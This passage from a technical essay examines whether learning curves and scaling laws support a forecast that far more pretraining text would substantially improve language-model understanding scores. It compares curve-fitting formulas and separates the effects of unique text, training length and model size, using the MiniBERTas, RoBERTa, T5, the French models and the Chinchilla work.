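| 100 million | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| 1 billion | 64.5 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| 30 billion | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.3 |
| 300 billion (10 times more) | 78.6 | 83.9 | 77.0 |
| 3 trillion (100 times more) | 79.6 | 89.6 | 77.0 |

Curves A and B differ by at most 1.3 points at the five measured sizes. With 100 times more text, A gains 4 points and B gains 14. Curve C stays within 0.8 points of both over the measured range, then gains less than 2 points and practically levels off. All three are consistent with the 2020 forecast of further improvement, but only B is clearly consistent with the 2021 forecast of substantial improvement.

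The three curves also imply different degrees of saturation. At 30 billion words, curve A has made 82% of its total gain, B has made 52% and C has made 93%. On a plot scaled so that the asymptote is 1, a score of about 75 would look nearly saturated under C but only halfway up under B.

Real scores are too noisy to choose between these curves. COPA has 100 validation questions. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error from having only that many questions is

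√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.043

or about 4 points. That is more than three times the largest gap between A and B in the measured range. To make the 1.3-point gap at 1 billion words twice the standard error, COPA would need about 5,500 questions. Testing three models helps only partly, because all three answer the same 100 questions. COPA and CommitmentBank are the smallest of the five tasks, so the error is smaller on the other three and on the average of all five.

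Training more models on between 1 billion and 30 billion words would not help much to distinguish curves A and B. They are never more than 1.9 points apart in that range, so separating them would take large test sets. At 300 billion words they are 5.3 points apart, so the most useful extra model would have been one trained on an amount of data within the forecast range.

### How well fitted curves extrapolate

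Viering and Loog list 14 formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves, and two are algebraically the same as those in the preprint and the published paper. In the most extensive study they reviewed, these two did better on larger datasets than the other four-parameter formulas when the researchers had enough of the curve to fit.

The evidence on prediction is less favourable. Viering and Loog describe a comparison by Gu and colleagues that included both formulas, in which a simpler power law with an asymptote extrapolated best overall. In another study, covering 121 datasets, an exponential curve had the lowest error on 64 and a power law on only 13, but the researchers measured the error only on points they had used in the fit. The studies used different data, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a good fit to the measured points doesn't establish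 which formula predicts best.

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai at Google tested this in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022). They pretrained an image model and measured its error on new images after showing it ten labelled examples of each category. They fitted five power laws to its error at up to 500 million pretraining examples. The exponents, which set how fast the error falls towards its limit, ranged from −0.24 to −0.40, yet the five curves overlapped almost completely. The curve with an exponent of −0.24 fitted the measured points best, but the curve with −0.40 best predicted the error between 1 billion and 2 billion examples.

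They therefore judged formulas by their errors on points left out of the fit. They assembled about 90 tasks in image classification, translation and language modelling, fitted each curve to the lower half of its data range and predicted the upper half. They also proposed a new formula:

(y − y∞) / (y₀ − y)^s = b · x^c

Here y is the error after x examples, y₀ is the error from random guessing and y∞ is the asymptote. The values of b, c and s come from the fit. The formula is an ordinary power law with an asymptote when s is 0, and the logistic curve from the preprint when s is 1. The extra parameter, s, lets the formula follow a curve that starts near guessing and only later settles into a power law. The formula gave the best predictions on more than 70% of the image tasks. On ten noisy language-task curves, it did no better overall than one of the older formulas.

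These tests reach only about twice as far as the data in the fit. The forecast from New York University reaches 10 to 100 times as far, so even a formula that does well on this benchmark has not been tested over that range.

#### Curves with breaks

All the formulas so far describe a curve that keeps moving in one direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that can also change direction. It joins several power laws smoothly, and each join is a break. With one break, it is

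y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ · f)

In this formula, y is the error or other score, x is the amount of data, a is the limit, and b sets the height of the curve. On a plot with logarithmic axes, c₀ is the steepness before the break, c₁ is the change in steepness, d is the amount of data at which the break occurs, and f sets how gradual the break is.

Caballero and colleagues compared five formulas on Google's benchmark, and their own extrapolated most accurately on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. Google's formula had been the most accurate on most of the image tasks when compared with three older formulas, but in this comparison it was the most accurate on only 14% of them. Caballero and colleagues also report successful extrapolations over much longer ranges, including one to more than 100,000 times the largest amount of computation used in the fit. Long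 projections can work, at least when researchers increase model size and data together in the best proportions.

The formula needs six parameters for one break and three more for each further break. Zhang and colleagues had data for only five amounts of text, which is too few to determine even the one-break version. With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so its predictions matter more than its fit.

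Even this formula cannot reliably predict a sharp break using only data from before the break. Caballero and colleagues trained a model to add four-digit numbers, using different amounts of training data and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each amount. The curve turned sharply at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only when the fit included points past the turn, from at least 720 examples. If an understanding task had a sharp break at 200 billion words, a curve that ended at 30 billion could not reliably predict it.

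#### Curves that get worse with more data

Breaks and reversals also occur outside deep learning. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained 28 learning algorithms on 265 tabular datasets. They call a curve well behaved if error never rises with more data and the gains per example keep shrinking. About 14% of the curves significantly violated at least one of these conditions, almost twice the earlier estimate. In about 7% of the curves from a curated group of 72 datasets, error rose and had not recovered by the largest training set.

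A late rise on a logarithmic axis does not by itself break the second rule. Curve A gains about 0.1 points per million words between 1 million and 10 million words, and about 0.4 points per billion words between 1 billion and 30 billion. The second stretch looks much steeper on the plot, even though each word in it adds far less to the score.

The estimate rose partly because Yan and colleagues sampled the curves more densely, using about 27 training-set sizes for every tenfold increase in data, four times as many as the earlier version of the database. A dip can easily fall between two widely spaced points, and Zhang and colleagues had one size per tenfold increase, followed by the thirtyfold gap. Irregular curves are also harder to fit. The typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times larger on curves where more data sometimes made performance worse.

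The 14% figure is not the chance that a language model's curve will be irregular, because the datasets were small and the rate depended heavily on the algorithm. The curves were irregular 1.5% of the time for decision trees and 28% of the time for a simple neural network. Putting the inputs on a standard scale removed most of the neural network's irregularities, so some of them came from the training setup. Language-model tasks also have irregular curves, but those need separate evidence.

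#### Choices made while fitting

Researchers make many choices besides the formula when they fit a curve, and often don't report them. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating performance to model size, data or computation. Of these, 45 gave a fitted law but only 28 described how they fitted it. Most did not report testing the law meaningfully. Li and colleagues also found no agreement on how far beyond the data a researcher can safely project.

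They then refitted three collections of language-model results, changing one choice at a time. They wanted to predict how many tokens of text a developer should use per model parameter to get the best result from a given amount of computation. A common rule of thumb is 20. The predicted best ratio at large scales was below 18 when they fitted only models with 18 or fewer tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they fitted only models with 22 or more.

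The fitted law also depended on the starting point. Fitting software usually begins with a guess at the parameters and adjusts it until the error stops falling, so it can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best available. Li and colleagues tried several strategies, including a search from 4,500 starting points, and on some of the data these produced noticeably different laws. Their study concerns prediction loss and model size, so its numbers do not apply to SuperGLUE scores. But the same difficulty arises with the exponential formula, because it also has several parameters that can compensate for one another.

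Zhang and colleagues reported their method fairly well by the standards of this survey. They gave the formula, named the fitting routine (SciPy's curve_fit), disclosed the repeated RoBERTa-base results and released their code. But the paper does not give starting values for the fit, and neither version reports a test of the fitted SuperGLUE curves on held-out results.

### Making a projection testable

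The simplest test of a projection is to leave out the models trained on the most data, fit the curve to the rest and see how well it predicts the missing scores. Viering and Loog recommend splitting learning-curve data this way, as researchers split ordinary data into training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues could have fitted their curves to the models trained on up to 1 billion words and predicted RoBERTa-base's scores.

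In the invented example, such a test would rule out some curves. A logistic curve with a floor of 54, a ceiling of 70, k = 1.25 and m = 8.66 stays within a point of curve A up to 1 billion words, but at 30 billion it gives 68.5, about 7 points too low. A researcher who saw only the four smaller sizes could easily have drawn this curve and concluded that the task was close to saturation. However, the test covers only a thirtyfold extrapolation, while the forecast goes up to a hundredfold. RoBERTa-base also differs from the smaller models in more than the amount of text, so a wrong prediction would not necessarily mean that the formula was wrong.

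A second safeguard is to fit several formulas and publish all the projections. Viering and Loog advise trying several and reporting the parameters and quality of the best fit, but for a forecast the disagreement between formulas is also useful. If a logistic curve, an exponential curve and a power law all project a gain of about 10 points, the choice among them hardly matters, but if they project gains of 2, 4 and 14 points, the data do not yet support a forecast of any particular size. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) compares extrapolations from five formulas on image and language results in which three quantities vary at once.

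The third safeguard is an interval around the projected score. Researchers can estimate it by resampling the models and test questions with replacement many times and refitting the curve each time. The spread of the projections then reflects the noise in the scores. This needs several independently trained models at the largest size, because resampling a single model would only produce copies of it and make the interval too narrow. The interval should also cover projections from the different formulas, since resampling with one formula doesn't show how much the choice of formula affects the projection. A Bayesian method can instead assign probabilities to many possible curves and report the range of their predictions. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) applies one to image, translation and language-model curves, including some where performance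 temporarily gets worse.

An interval covering curves A, B and C at 3 trillion words would have to span at least 77 to 90, compared with a score of about 75 at 30 billion. Before testing larger models, a forecaster would also need to say how many points count as "substantial". With a threshold of 5 points, a later score of 78 would count against the forecast and 85 would support it.

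## What changed along the curve besides the amount of text

On the New York University plots, the horizontal axis shows the amount of unique pretraining text, but as that amount grows, the models also see more tokens in training, and the last model learns from different kinds of text. Both changes are largest between 1 billion and 30 billion words, where the understanding scores rise most, so a curve that fits the scores well can still mislead about the effect of unique text. Other researchers who changed one factor at a time found little benefit from unique text alone in roughly that range, at least for the training lengths they tried.

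### From the MiniBERTas to RoBERTa-base

The MiniBERTas were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books, the same kinds of text as BERT. In *The MiniBERTas*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain that they left out the rest of RoBERTa's text because parts of it were too hard to obtain or reproduce. They considered BERT's sources "decently representative" of the whole, but these make up only a tenth of RoBERTa's 160 gigabytes. According to Liu and colleagues, the rest is 76 gigabytes of news articles, 38 gigabytes of web pages shared and upvoted on Reddit, and 31 gigabytes of stories.

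The stories could affect the Winograd probing result in particular. Their compilers filtered web text for passages that resemble Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles on which that task is based. The stories enter the training text between 1 billion and 30 billion words, the same range in which the task's curve rises. The rise might therefore be due to the selection of these roughly 6 billion words rather than to the larger amount of text.

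Training length also changed a great deal. According to the appendix to the RoBERTa paper, the base model had the same schedule as the larger one, so it also saw about 2.1 trillion tokens, in some 50 passes. Raffel and colleagues, who built T5, estimate the total at 2.2 trillion.

The MiniBERTas' model card, *RoBERTa Pretrained on Smaller Datasets*, lists much shorter training schedules. The table below arranges the nine models that are the same size as RoBERTa-base by schedule and gives their perplexities on held-out text.

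| Steps × sequences per step | Tokens seen, at most | 10 million words | 100 million words | 1 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 512 | 2.6 billion | 10.78 | – | – |
| 10,000 × 1,024 | 5.2 billion | 11.31 | – | – |
| 31,000 × 512 | 8.1 billion | 11.58 | 5.02 | – |
| 31,000 × 1,024 | 16 billion | – | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| 100,000 × 512 | 26 billion | – | 4.99 | 3.93 |
| 31,000 × 4,096 | 65 billion | – | – | 3.84 |

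The token totals are upper limits because Warstadt and colleagues report only the maximum number of steps, and they stopped a run early if perplexity on held-out text had not improved for 100 million tokens.

Each row of the table shows one schedule with different amounts of text, and each column shows one amount of text with different schedules. Within a row, going from 10 million to 100 million words lowers the loss by 0.84 nats, while going from 100 million to 1 billion lowers it by 0.08 nats on one schedule and 0.24 on another. Within a column, every longer schedule lowers perplexity with 1 billion words but raises it with 10 million. These are single runs, and the batch size varies as well as the number of tokens, but the pattern makes sense because a model benefits from longer training only if it has enough text to learn from.

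The best model trained on 1 billion words saw at most 65 billion tokens, and RoBERTa-base saw at least 32 times as many. It saw at least 80 and 130 times as many as the other two models trained on 1 billion words. Unique text also grows thirtyfold between these models and RoBERTa-base, so the scores alone cannot show which increase raised them. The lower part of the curve is a fairer test of unique text because the ranges of maximum tokens seen overlap from one amount of text to the next. The comparison is weaker at 1 million words, where the models are also smaller.

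### RoBERTa with ten times more text

Liu and colleagues found that training the larger RoBERTa (355 million parameters) for five times as many steps raised its MNLI accuracy more than training it on ten times as much text. Their results on other tasks show the same pattern. The last column averages eight GLUE tasks.

| Text | Steps | Passes, roughly | MNLI | RTE | SQuAD 2.0 | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
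| 16 GB | 100,000 | 105 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| 160 GB | 100,000 | 10 | 89.3 | 82.7 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| 160 GB | 300,000 | 31 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| 160 GB | 500,000 | 52 | 90.2 | 86.6 | 89.4 | 88.9 |

On average, the model gained 0.1 points from the extra text and 1.0 from the extra training steps. RTE, one of the five tasks behind the New York University forecast, fell by almost 2 points when the text grew and recovered only with longer training. RTE has a small dataset, so part of that change is probably noise.

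Even the small gain from extra text may not come from its quantity. Liu and colleagues note that their experiments "conflate increases in data size and diversity", because they added new kinds of text. They also did not train for 500,000 steps on the original 16 gigabytes, which would have taken about 520 passes, so the gain from longer training may depend on having the larger corpus.

They also trained models close to RoBERTa-base in size on the 16 gigabytes. The best of these processed about 131 billion tokens in training and scored 85.2 on MNLI. RoBERTa-base, which had ten times as much text and processed 16 times as many tokens, scored 87.6. If more text and longer training affect the base model as they did the larger one, most of this 2.4-point gap comes from longer training.

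### T5 on repeated text

The T5 experiment better isolates the effect of the amount of unique text, because Raffel and colleagues cut down a single web corpus, C4, and trained each model on 34 billion tokens, counting repeats. The full corpus is so large that the model trained on it, listed first in the table, never saw the same text twice.

| Unique tokens | Words, roughly | Passes | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
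|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 26 billion | 1 | 83.28 | 71.36 |
| 537 million | 400 million | 64 | 82.87 | 72.03 |
| 134 million | 100 million | 256 | 82.62 | 69.97 |
| 34 million | 25 million | 1,024 | 79.55 | 64.76 |
| 8 million | 6 million | 4,096 | 76.34 | 59.29 |

Ten separate runs with unrepeated text had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on SuperGLUE, so the difference between 71.36 and 72.03 is probably noise. Scores clearly fell only when the corpus shrank further. On the smallest corpora the training loss also became very low, which Raffel and colleagues took as a sign that the models were memorising the text.

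Without pretraining, the same model scored 53.04 on SuperGLUE. Pretraining it on 100 million words gave 92% of the improvement that 26 billion words gave. This seems to contradict the New York University curves, in which scores on most SuperGLUE tasks improve fastest after 1 billion words.

In their published paper, Zhang and colleagues listed three differences that might explain the disagreement:

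- T5 trained for a fixed number of steps, while the MiniBERTas stopped early.
- T5 received a short text label before each example, telling it which task to perform.
- T5 has both an encoder and a decoder, a second network that writes out the answer, and so has about twice as many parameters as RoBERTa-base.

Early stopping is the most plausible of these explanations for the small corpora. A model's perplexity can stop improving while its representations are still becoming more useful for other tasks, and a run that stops then misses the later gains. But early stopping explains less at 1 billion words, where the MiniBERTas could train on 16 to 65 billion tokens, similar to T5's 34 billion. The mismatch is larger at the top of the curve, where RoBERTa-base trained on about 60 times as many tokens as any model in the T5 table. The New York University comparison therefore includes an increase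 in training length that the T5 comparison was designed to exclude.

The other two differences are harder to judge. There is no obvious reason why task labels should help a model with little pretraining text more than one with a lot. A larger model might extract more from a small corpus, but Raffel and colleagues thought that repetition might also harm larger models more.

A fourth difference, which may matter more than the labels, is that Raffel and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all the SuperGLUE tasks together, whereas Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on each task separately. On a task as small as COPA, a model also fine-tuned on the larger tasks may depend less on pretraining. This could flatten the T5 results even if the New York University curves are right for models fine-tuned on one task at a time.

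When Raffel and colleagues trained the same model on about 1 trillion tokens instead of 34 billion, its SuperGLUE score rose from 71.36 to 73.90. At four characters per token, C4's 745 gigabytes hold only about 190 billion tokens, so the longer run probably made five or six passes over the corpus, although they wrote that C4 was large enough to avoid repeats. The model therefore probably saw 31 times as many tokens but only about 5 times as much unique text. Since 64 passes over a much smaller corpus had done no harm, longer training probably accounts for most of the gain.

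Model size had a larger effect than either. Quadrupling the parameters alone raised the score to 78.04, while quadrupling only the number of steps, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, raised it to 74.72. The New York University models trained on 10 million words or more are all the same size, so their curves don't include any gains from larger models.

### The kind of text

The T5 experiments also compared corpora from different sources, again training each model on 34 billion tokens. A 20-gigabyte corpus of Wikipedia and books, nearly the same mixture as the MiniBERTas', gave a SuperGLUE score of 73.24. The 745-gigabyte web corpus gave 71.36, and an unfiltered 6.1-terabyte version of it gave 68.04.

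The advantage of the smaller corpus comes almost entirely from one task, MultiRC, which asks questions about short passages. Many of the passages come from fiction, as does much of the books corpus. The share of questions the model answered completely correctly rose from 25.78% to 50.93%. Similarly, a 35-gigabyte news corpus improved the score on ReCoRD, a task built from news articles, from 68.16 to 73.72. Without the books, 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia gave an overall score of only 68.01.

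These are large effects for corpora that differ mainly in their sources. They do not transfer directly to the New York University curves, because neither MultiRC nor ReCoRD is among the five tasks that Zhang and colleagues used. The direction of the bias is also uncertain. RoBERTa's extra news and web pages may have helped it on tasks that draw on such text, but T5's average SuperGLUE score was higher with Wikipedia and books than with the web corpus. The University of Washington group found that a broader mixture improved every group of probes. The effect of the change in sources therefore has to be measured separately for each task.

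### Small French corpora

The closest parallel to the top of the New York University curve comes from French. *CamemBERT* (Martin, Muller and colleagues, 2019) compares encoders with RoBERTa's design trained on different amounts of web text. The full corpus has 138 gigabytes, or 32.7 billion tokens, and the smallest has 4 gigabytes, or about 1 billion tokens. The paper reports that the 4-gigabyte corpus gave results as good as the larger ones on four tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

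With 100,000 steps of 8,192 sequences, each model saw about 0.4 trillion tokens. The model with 4 gigabytes therefore repeated its text around 440 times, and the model with the full corpus made about 13 passes. The amount of unique text differs by about the same factor as between the largest MiniBERTas and RoBERTa-base. Here, though, the training length and the kind of text stayed the same, and the advantage of the larger corpus disappeared.

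But the French tasks were less demanding. Three of the four involve labelling parts of speech, sentence structure or names, and models learn most of this from small corpora. The inference task had more than 100,000 training examples, far more than COPA or CommitmentBank, so the model depended less on pretraining. Martin and colleagues also stopped training at 100,000 steps for practical reasons, when performance still seemed to be rising. A longer run might have shown a difference between the two corpora.

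In *On the importance of pre-training data volume for compact language models*, Micheli, d'Hoffschmidt and Fleuret (2020) pretrained models on six different amounts of French web text and tested them on a harder task, in which the model read a paragraph and picked out the words that answered a question. The F1 score measures the overlap between the chosen words and the correct answer.

| Pretraining text | F1 score |
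|---|---|
| None | 17.76 |
| 10 MB | 58.18 |
| 100 MB | 68.50 |
| 500 MB | 69.50 |
| 1 GB | 69.35 |
| 2 GB | 70.96 |
| 4 GB | 69.76 |

Every pretrained model trained for 200,000 steps and processed about 13 billion tokens. The score rose by 10 points between 10 and 100 megabytes and by little more than 1 point between 100 megabytes and 4 gigabytes.

The model's small size may explain this apparent early saturation. It has only 17 million parameters, about a seventh as many as RoBERTa-base. The two CamemBERT models, with 110 million and 355 million parameters, scored 88 and 92 on the same task, so much higher scores were possible. Micheli and colleagues warned that the number of training steps might also have limited the scores, but when they trained on the 2-gigabyte corpus for 300,000 steps, the loss fell further and the F1 score did not improve.

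Zhang and colleagues cite both French studies. They accurately report the flat scores in the question-answering study, but say of CamemBERT only that French models "can already learn a lot from small-scale pretraining". They leave out the finding most relevant to their forecast, that about 30 times more text brought no clear gain.

### Better training methods on a fixed amount of text

Researchers can also limit the amount of text and try to improve everything else. The BabyLM Challenge, which Alex Warstadt, a co-author of the 2020 forecast, helps to organise, has invited them to do this since 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, one allowing fewer than 10 million words of training text and the other fewer than 100 million. The organisers chose these amounts to resemble what a child might encounter, but *BabyBabelLM*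 (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first two corpora was of a suitable kind for this aim. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps both limits for the fourth challenge and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

Entrants may make at most 10 passes through the text but may use as much computation as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). In 2025 the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was an encoder that, like RoBERTa, learns by filling in masked tokens. Its method of choosing which tokens to mask changed as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in masked tokens with predicting the next word. No system could exceed the text limit, so the ranking depends on how well each one used the text it was allowed.

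The MiniBERTas show what one method achieves with 10 million or 100 million words, and a better method would raise the lower part of the curve. If it raised the upper part less, the curve would be flatter and the forecast gain from more text would be smaller. That gain would stay the same if the method raised every point equally.

A comparison in *MosaicBERT* (Nadeem, Sardana and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how much the training method can matter. After 24 hours of training on Wikipedia and books on a single graphics card, BERT's original method gave an average GLUE score of 73.6, and a modernised method, CrammingBERT, gave 80.4. The original BERT reached about the same score, 81.0, with much more computation, so in this case the newer method mostly made learning faster.

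### How much to credit to unique text

The evidence that more unique text helps is strong up to about 100 million words. Below that amount, the MiniBERTas, T5 and the French question-answering models all did much worse with less text, even when trained for just as long. Between 100 million and 1 billion words, the benefit is smaller and depends on the training schedule and the task.

Nobody can tell from the published scores how much of the rise between 1 billion and 30 billion words came from the additional text and how much from longer training. To find out, researchers would need to train two more models of RoBERTa-base's size. The first would be trained on 30 billion words but for only 65 billion tokens, the same number as the best 1-billion-word MiniBERTa. If it scored little better than that MiniBERTa, the additional text by itself would have contributed little. The second would be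 trained on 1 billion words for 2.1 trillion tokens, the same number as RoBERTa-base. This would mean repeating the text almost 1,600 times, which could lower the model's score. T5 lost more than 6 points on SuperGLUE when its text was repeated 1,024 times, although that corpus was much smaller.

The second model would probably score badly, but that wouldn't prove that RoBERTa-base owed its whole advantage to new text. A large corpus also lets a model train for longer before repetition becomes harmful, so part of the gain requires both more text and longer training and can't be credited to either alone.

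Zhang and colleagues specify only that a model should have 10 to 100 times more pretraining data, not how long it should train, and this matters for the forecast. If developers keep the training length at 2.1 trillion tokens, a model with ten times more text makes about 5 passes instead of 50, and a model with a hundred times more sees only about half of its text, once. T5 lost nothing measurable from 64 passes, so the gain from reducing repetition this way could be small. If developers instead keep the number of passes at about 50, the model sees 21 trillion tokens with ten times more text and 210 trillion with a hundred times more, and the computation grows by the same factors. The last step of the New York University curve raised both text and tokens seen at least thirtyfold, so it better supports a forecast in which both continue to grow.

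## From more text to lower prediction loss

In hundreds of training runs, researchers have found that the pretraining loss usually falls with more text according to a simple formula. For a model the size of RoBERTa-base, though, the formula implies that adding text beyond 40 billion tokens would lower the loss by at most about 0.3 to 0.4 nats, and about half of that would come from the first tenfold increase in text.

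### How the loss law developed

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained models on increasingly large portions of the same datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, once there was enough data to do better than guessing, error fell as a power law, so each tenfold increase in data reduced it by the same percentage.

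Hestness and colleagues trained language models on 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection, enlarging the models along with the text. The loss of the word-predicting models was proportional to D^(−0.066), where D is the amount of text. Ten times more text lowered the loss by 14%, and at that rate halving it would take about 39,000 times more text. They expected the power law to end eventually in a third region, after guessing and steady improvement, where no amount of data can remove the remaining error.

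In January 2020, ten months before the New York University preprint, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended this work to transformers, the type of network behind both RoBERTa and GPT-3. They varied the model from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that store a vector for each vocabulary entry, and varied the text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. For a large model with limited text they found

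L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

where L is the loss in nats and D is the number of tokens in the corpus. Ten times more text lowers this loss by 20%. The curve showed no sign of levelling off, although it must do so somewhere, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their largest corpus was a little over half the size of RoBERTa's, so in 2020 the loss at 10 to 100 times more text was an extrapolation too.

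Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the limit into the formula. They trained more than 400 generative models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the pretraining loss in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
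- D is the number of tokens it sees in training.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which remains because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and α set how much loss a model of limited size adds, and how fast that part shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β do the same for a limited amount of training text.

The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The last two terms shrink towards zero independently, so the predicted loss of a model of fixed size N stays above E + A / N^α, however much text it is trained on.

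### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about data

The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the model's size (N) times the amount of training text (D), so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, which means multiplying each by roughly 3.2.

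They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection. The authors note that some of the test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training corpus, which would make its results look better than they should.

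Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their runs, so when they measured a model partway through a run, its learning rate was still high. These measurements therefore made short training look worse than it was.

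Later work points to other causes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the vocabulary vectors out of their parameter counts. These vectors make up a large share of a small model's parameters but a negligible share of a large one's, so leaving them out distorts the trend among small models. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as computation raised to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 0.50. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary vectors.

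Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets. They then removed its disagreement with Hoffmann's result by correcting how they counted the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up period at the start of training, and settings that should have changed with model size. They found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential. Both studies support Hoffmann's conclusion about data but reject Hoffmann's explanation of the disagreement.

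### The forecast's case worked through

RoBERTa-base has 125 million parameters, and its corpus has about 40 billion tokens. With Hoffmann's constants, the size term is 406.4 / 125,000,000^0.34 = 0.72 nats, and the text term is 410.7 / 40,000,000,000^0.28 = 0.44 nats. Adding the 1.69 nats for an ideal predictor gives a loss of 2.85. Ten times more text would lower the text term to 0.23, and a hundred times more would lower it to 0.12, while the other two terms would stay the same.

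*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found errors in these constants by recovering 240 of the original results from positions and colours in a published plot and refitting the same formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents, which makes the text term about 13% too large for a typical corpus. Their fitting software had also stopped too early, as one of them later confirmed. The published uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The constants also implied that developers should use 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20.

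The refit gives E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and its best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) provides a third set of constants by fitting the formula to results on C4, the web corpus used to train T5, with α and β both set to 0.353. The table shows the predicted loss of a 125-million-parameter model under each set.

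| Tokens seen | Hoffmann | Besiroglu refit | C4 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.87 |
| 400 billion | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.72 |
| 4 trillion | 2.53 | 2.60 | 2.65 |
| Unlimited | 2.41 | 2.55 | 2.60 |

The three columns nearly agree at 40 billion tokens, where there are many measurements, and differ most in the bottom row. The first tenfold increase in tokens lowers the loss by 0.15 to 0.21 nats, and the second by 0.07 to 0.11. Under the refit, more text could lower the loss of a model trained on 4 trillion tokens by only another 0.05 nats, which is not much more than the standard error of 0.03 on E alone.

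Sustained gains therefore need larger models as well as more text. The next table uses the refit to compare a model of fixed size with models that grow to maintain 20 tokens per parameter.

| Tokens seen | Loss at 125 million parameters | Size at 20 tokens per parameter | Loss at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 2.83 | 2 billion | 2.37 |
| 400 billion | 2.67 | 20 billion | 2.06 |
| 4 trillion | 2.60 | 200 billion | 1.92 |

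Each tenfold increase in text lowers the loss about twice as much when the model grows with the text, although the second increase still helps less than the first. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on the original 40 billion tokens does better than one with 125 million parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, and uses about a sixth of the computation. For developers in 2020 who wanted a lower loss than RoBERTa-base, enlarging the model was a much better use of computation than training the same model on a hundred times more text.

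All of these constants come from generative models, so they only illustrate the shape of the curve for RoBERTa, whose gap-filling task is easier. The best MiniBERTa trained on 1 billion words had a perplexity of 3.8, a loss of about 1.35 nats, which is below every estimate of E given here. The formula is also unrealistic for very small corpora. At 1 million words, the refit gives a loss of about 15 nats, whereas guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give 10.8.

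The closest evidence for masked training comes from diffusion language models, which usually learn to fill in masked tokens and can write text by filling in a passage over several steps. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits Hoffmann's formula to such models and gets exponents similar to those of ordinary generative models. However, for the same computation, the best diffusion model is smaller and uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than under Hoffmann's rule. If RoBERTa resembles these models, more training data would have helped it more than the tables imply.

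### Does a small model gain as much as a large one?

Hoffmann's formula adds the size term and the text term, so a tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by the same number of nats for a model with 125 million parameters as for one with 70 billion. Kaplan and colleagues combined the two differently:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Here N_c and D_c are constants that set the scale, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for model size and text. When the model is small, the first term inside the brackets is so large that changing the second barely affects the loss. RoBERTa-base, for example, has about 85 million parameters, excluding its vocabulary vectors. With Kaplan's fitted constants, the formula gives it a loss of 2.80 nats at 40 billion tokens, and unlimited text would lower that by less than 0.01 nats.

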